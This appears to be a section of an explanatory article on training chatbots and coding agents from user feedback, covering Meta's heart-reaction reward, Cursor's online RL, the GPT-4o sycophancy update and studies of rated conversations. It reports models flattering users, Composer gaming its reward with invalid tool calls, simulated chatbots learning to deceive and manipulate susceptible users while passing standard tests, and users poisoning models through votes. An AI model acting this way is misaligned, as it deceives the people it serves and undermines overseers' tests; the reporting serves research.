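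They trained a small Llama model to predict the probability P that a response will get a heart, given the prompt and the earlier conversation. For each response,

loss = −log(P) if the user gave a heart, and −log(1 − P) if not

A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%. This makes the predictions higher than the real rates, but they can still be used to rank responses by how likely they are to get a heart. On later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

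Han and colleagues tested what is lost without pairs. They took the helpfulness data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, kept one random response from each pair and labelled it good or bad according to the worker's choice. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But a missing heart reaction is a weaker label than a crowdworker's rejection, because a user may like a response without reacting to it.

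The predicted chance of a heart then becomes one reward among several. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Both are equally safe, so the comparison depends on

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + w × hearts

| Weight on hearts (w) | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
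| 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The flattering response wins once w exceeds 0.2. Han and colleagues tried the same three weights, with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but they applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding three scores for every response.

### Meta's live test

Before using the heart model for training, the researchers checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. The model scored ten chatbot versions' responses to 10,000 user prompts, and the researchers compared the average scores with the change in hearts when people used those versions. The correlation was 0.95, with a rough 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.99. A test made from users' prompts and reactions can predict the same kind of reaction in the same product very well. None of the ten versions had trained on the heart model's scores,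 so this result doesn't show whether the predictions stay accurate once a chatbot learns to raise those scores.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The researchers randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
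| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 280 extra hearts per million responses, which is hard to explain by chance. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

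Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%. That percentage means little, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time.

Training on hearts encouraged goodbyes because people often give a heart to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

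Response length hardly changed. The main difference was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

Meta analysed these conversations in de-identified form under the platform's terms of service, which is less explicit consent than WildChat's visitors gave.

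### Accepted suggestions in a code editor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on users' choices without a reward model in between. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The company gives its own account of the method in a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

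expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs about two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next round of training. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, the total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

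Even a simple label like "rejected" needs a definition. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who checks the code for 11 seconds before accepting it would therefore count as dissatisfied.

Cursor now applies the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's March 2026 account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor releases new versions as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether the programmer accepted it, because the programmer has had time to find mistakes.

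Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will notice. They also point out that a simulated user is never quite like a real one. But their argument holds only if the reward reflects what users want, and in both of these cases it didn't.

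*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares users' own signals with a reward model for training a video recommendation system. In a live test, training on users' signals raised watch time by 0.61%, training with a reward model raised it by 0.54%, and combining the two raised it by only 0.12%. The differences are small, and a recommender has fewer ways to win approval than a chatbot because it chooses among existing videos, while a chatbot can write whatever a user wants to hear.

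### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It believes the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI called this an early assessment,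 and neither of its two posts reports a test of the same update without the thumbs reward.

Before the update was released, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings can get more of them by flattering people, so the trial wasn't an independent check on the training.

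No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if live trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, weigh hands-on testing more heavily and offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback.

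OpenAI said in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from individual responses.

### Approval of harmful conversations

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest that users' approval can be misleading even when nobody has trained a model to seek it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for the risk that users would form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

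Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having actually adopted judgments or taken actions that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

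These ratings apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them. They don't show that the same users would have disliked a more careful response. Severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to select the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts, which Claude had written to provoke the same problems. This selection didn't make harmful responses much more or less common. The reward model didn't favour them as strongly as users appeared to in the thumbs data, but those data had different prompts and a different source of labels, so it's unclear which difference explains the weaker preference.

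Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down also affects privacy, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The researchers analysed the rated conversations with automated tools and report that nobody viewed user data without permission.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Simulations show how much worse the behaviour could become if a developer trained directly on such ratings. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had Claude write the opening situations and other language models play the users and rate the chatbot. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards its best-rated responses and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations. Within a few rounds, a model that had mostly behaved well was encouraging drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement and claiming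 that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in a therapy setting willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

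Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments used artificial prompts and ratings. They show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, but they don't measure how many real users would give such ratings.

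In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with simulated users, half of them susceptible. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more when giving advice about risky actions (0.81) and answering political questions (0.72). A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer. Most existing safety benchmarks also didn't predict which models would become harmful.

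The training procedure may offer some protection. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst responses from 160 conversations with different prompts, so even a rare harmful response could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five responses to the same prompt, so a model mostly learns from things it already does fairly often. They found that this preserves some of the caution a model starts with, but models still learned to exploit users in all three settings.

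Some users may also try to manipulate the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can plant false claims in a model or make the code it writes less secure for everyone.

### Ratings as a secondary signal

Meta later gave users' reactions a smaller role in another product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within 10 minutes, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in online training. They give four reasons:

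- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over useful questions.
- Many thumbs up come at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict a rating from the type of conversation without judging the response.
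- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The main reward instead comes from trained annotators, who compare responses in conversations, some of which are real users' chats. Automated checks remove identifying details from these chats before the annotators see them. The predicted user signals only help decide which sampled responses enter the training data.

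A reward model based on user traffic scored responses from Meta's twelfth version above those from the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons. A reward model based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less. Because of this, the team now treats an unusually high win rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, though more use doesn't necessarily mean people were better off.

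Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model that differed only in their training prompts, which came from users of the latest version for one copy and users of earlier versions for the other. In a live experiment, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the newer prompts. User prompts can evidently become less useful as the product changes, even when they come from the same service.
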